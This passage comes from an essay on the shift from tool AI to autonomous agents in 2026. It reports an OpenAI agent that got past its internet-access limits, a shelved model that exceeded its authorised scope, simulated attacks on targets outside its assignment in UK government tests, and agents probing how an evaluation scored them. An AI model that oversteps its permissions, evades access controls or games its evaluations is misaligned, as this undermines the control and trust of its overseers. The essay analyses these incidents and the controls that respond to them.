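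OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after the training run restarted. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) links this incident to a broader pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The pause covered training, testing and running OpenAI's most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

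Tools let a model act rather than only answer, so by wording the pause as it did, OpenAI was in effect treating its models' ability to act as the dangerous part. This is close to Karnofsky's advice to keep the first step and leave out the second. But OpenAI presented the pause as temporary, and its own figures for October show that its researchers were still giving tasks to coding agents that month.

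The most expensive decision may have been OpenAI's to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to sell a more capable agent, but it decided that this one wasn't fit for release, at least for a time.

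These problems might get worse as agents improve. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the version customers use has the safeguards on. But the comparison is a reason to doubt that overstepping will disappear on its own as agents become more competent.

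Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that, according to conventional wisdom, it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world until one is very sure it will be helpful. He thought that anyone who released a general AI as an agent to gain power would be ignoring that wisdom out of greed. The companies in 2026 followed it only in part. They released agents before they were very sure the agents would be helpful, stopped when something went wrong, and started again with more controls.

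In these incidents, agents exceeded their authority. An agent that stayed within its authority would avoid the problem and could still act, so a tool isn't the obvious alternative. A company could let an agent prepare a payment but not send it, or have a system like Scientist AI check each risky action first. Both options slow the agent down, and by Amdahl's law the delay takes up a larger share of the total time as the agent gets faster. The delay may still be worth accepting for payments, but not for spelling corrections. Developers will probably build agents with a range of permissions, and plain question-answering systems for cases where people only need an answer.

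### Agents without ends of their own

If the dominance claim is a prediction that builders will avoid goal-directed agency, these products and the clear trend toward agents count against it. Large firms are adopting agents, AI companies use them for much of their own work, and even serious incidents have so far led to delays and controls instead of a return to tools. The prediction hasn't failed completely, since most large firms weren't scaling agents in August 2026, and a survey of firms doesn't measure what share of AI use involves agents.

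The same products are consistent with the prediction if it is about machines with a will of their own, because, as Chai and Railton noted, people still supply most of the goals. The Hugging Face attack doesn't change this much. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. Nobody wanted them to pursue that sub-goal in that way, but it grew out of the evaluation they had been given, and they don't seem to have chosen it for its own sake.

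However, the prediction would then be right for a different reason than the argument gives. Builders are leaving out goals of the machine's own because customers pay for agents to achieve the customers' goals, not because agency is too much trouble. Builders are already putting a great deal of effort into agency. A firm that asks an agent to reduce its cloud-computing bill gains nothing if the agent decides to study ants instead. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also supports this explanation, because a model that merely exceeded its assignment was already too unreliable to sell.

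This commercial pressure is weaker where people want something other than work from a machine. A game character or an artificial companion might be more appealing if it had interests of its own, or seemed to. Drexler thinks that scientific curiosity and an old ambition to create human-like machines will lead people to build self-directed agents, even though competition doesn't require them. He also mentions agents that someone instructs to make as much money as possible, with no limit on how or for how long. The goal would still come from a person, but the agent's owner might have little control over what it did next.

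Research is another possible exception. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that "people still set our research priorities". If agents became better than people at judging which questions were worth asking, a laboratory that let them choose would have an advantage. Those agents would have much more initiative than today's coding agents, but they would still be choosing questions to serve the laboratory's aims. A laboratory would have little apparent reason to pay for an agent that was free to give up those aims.
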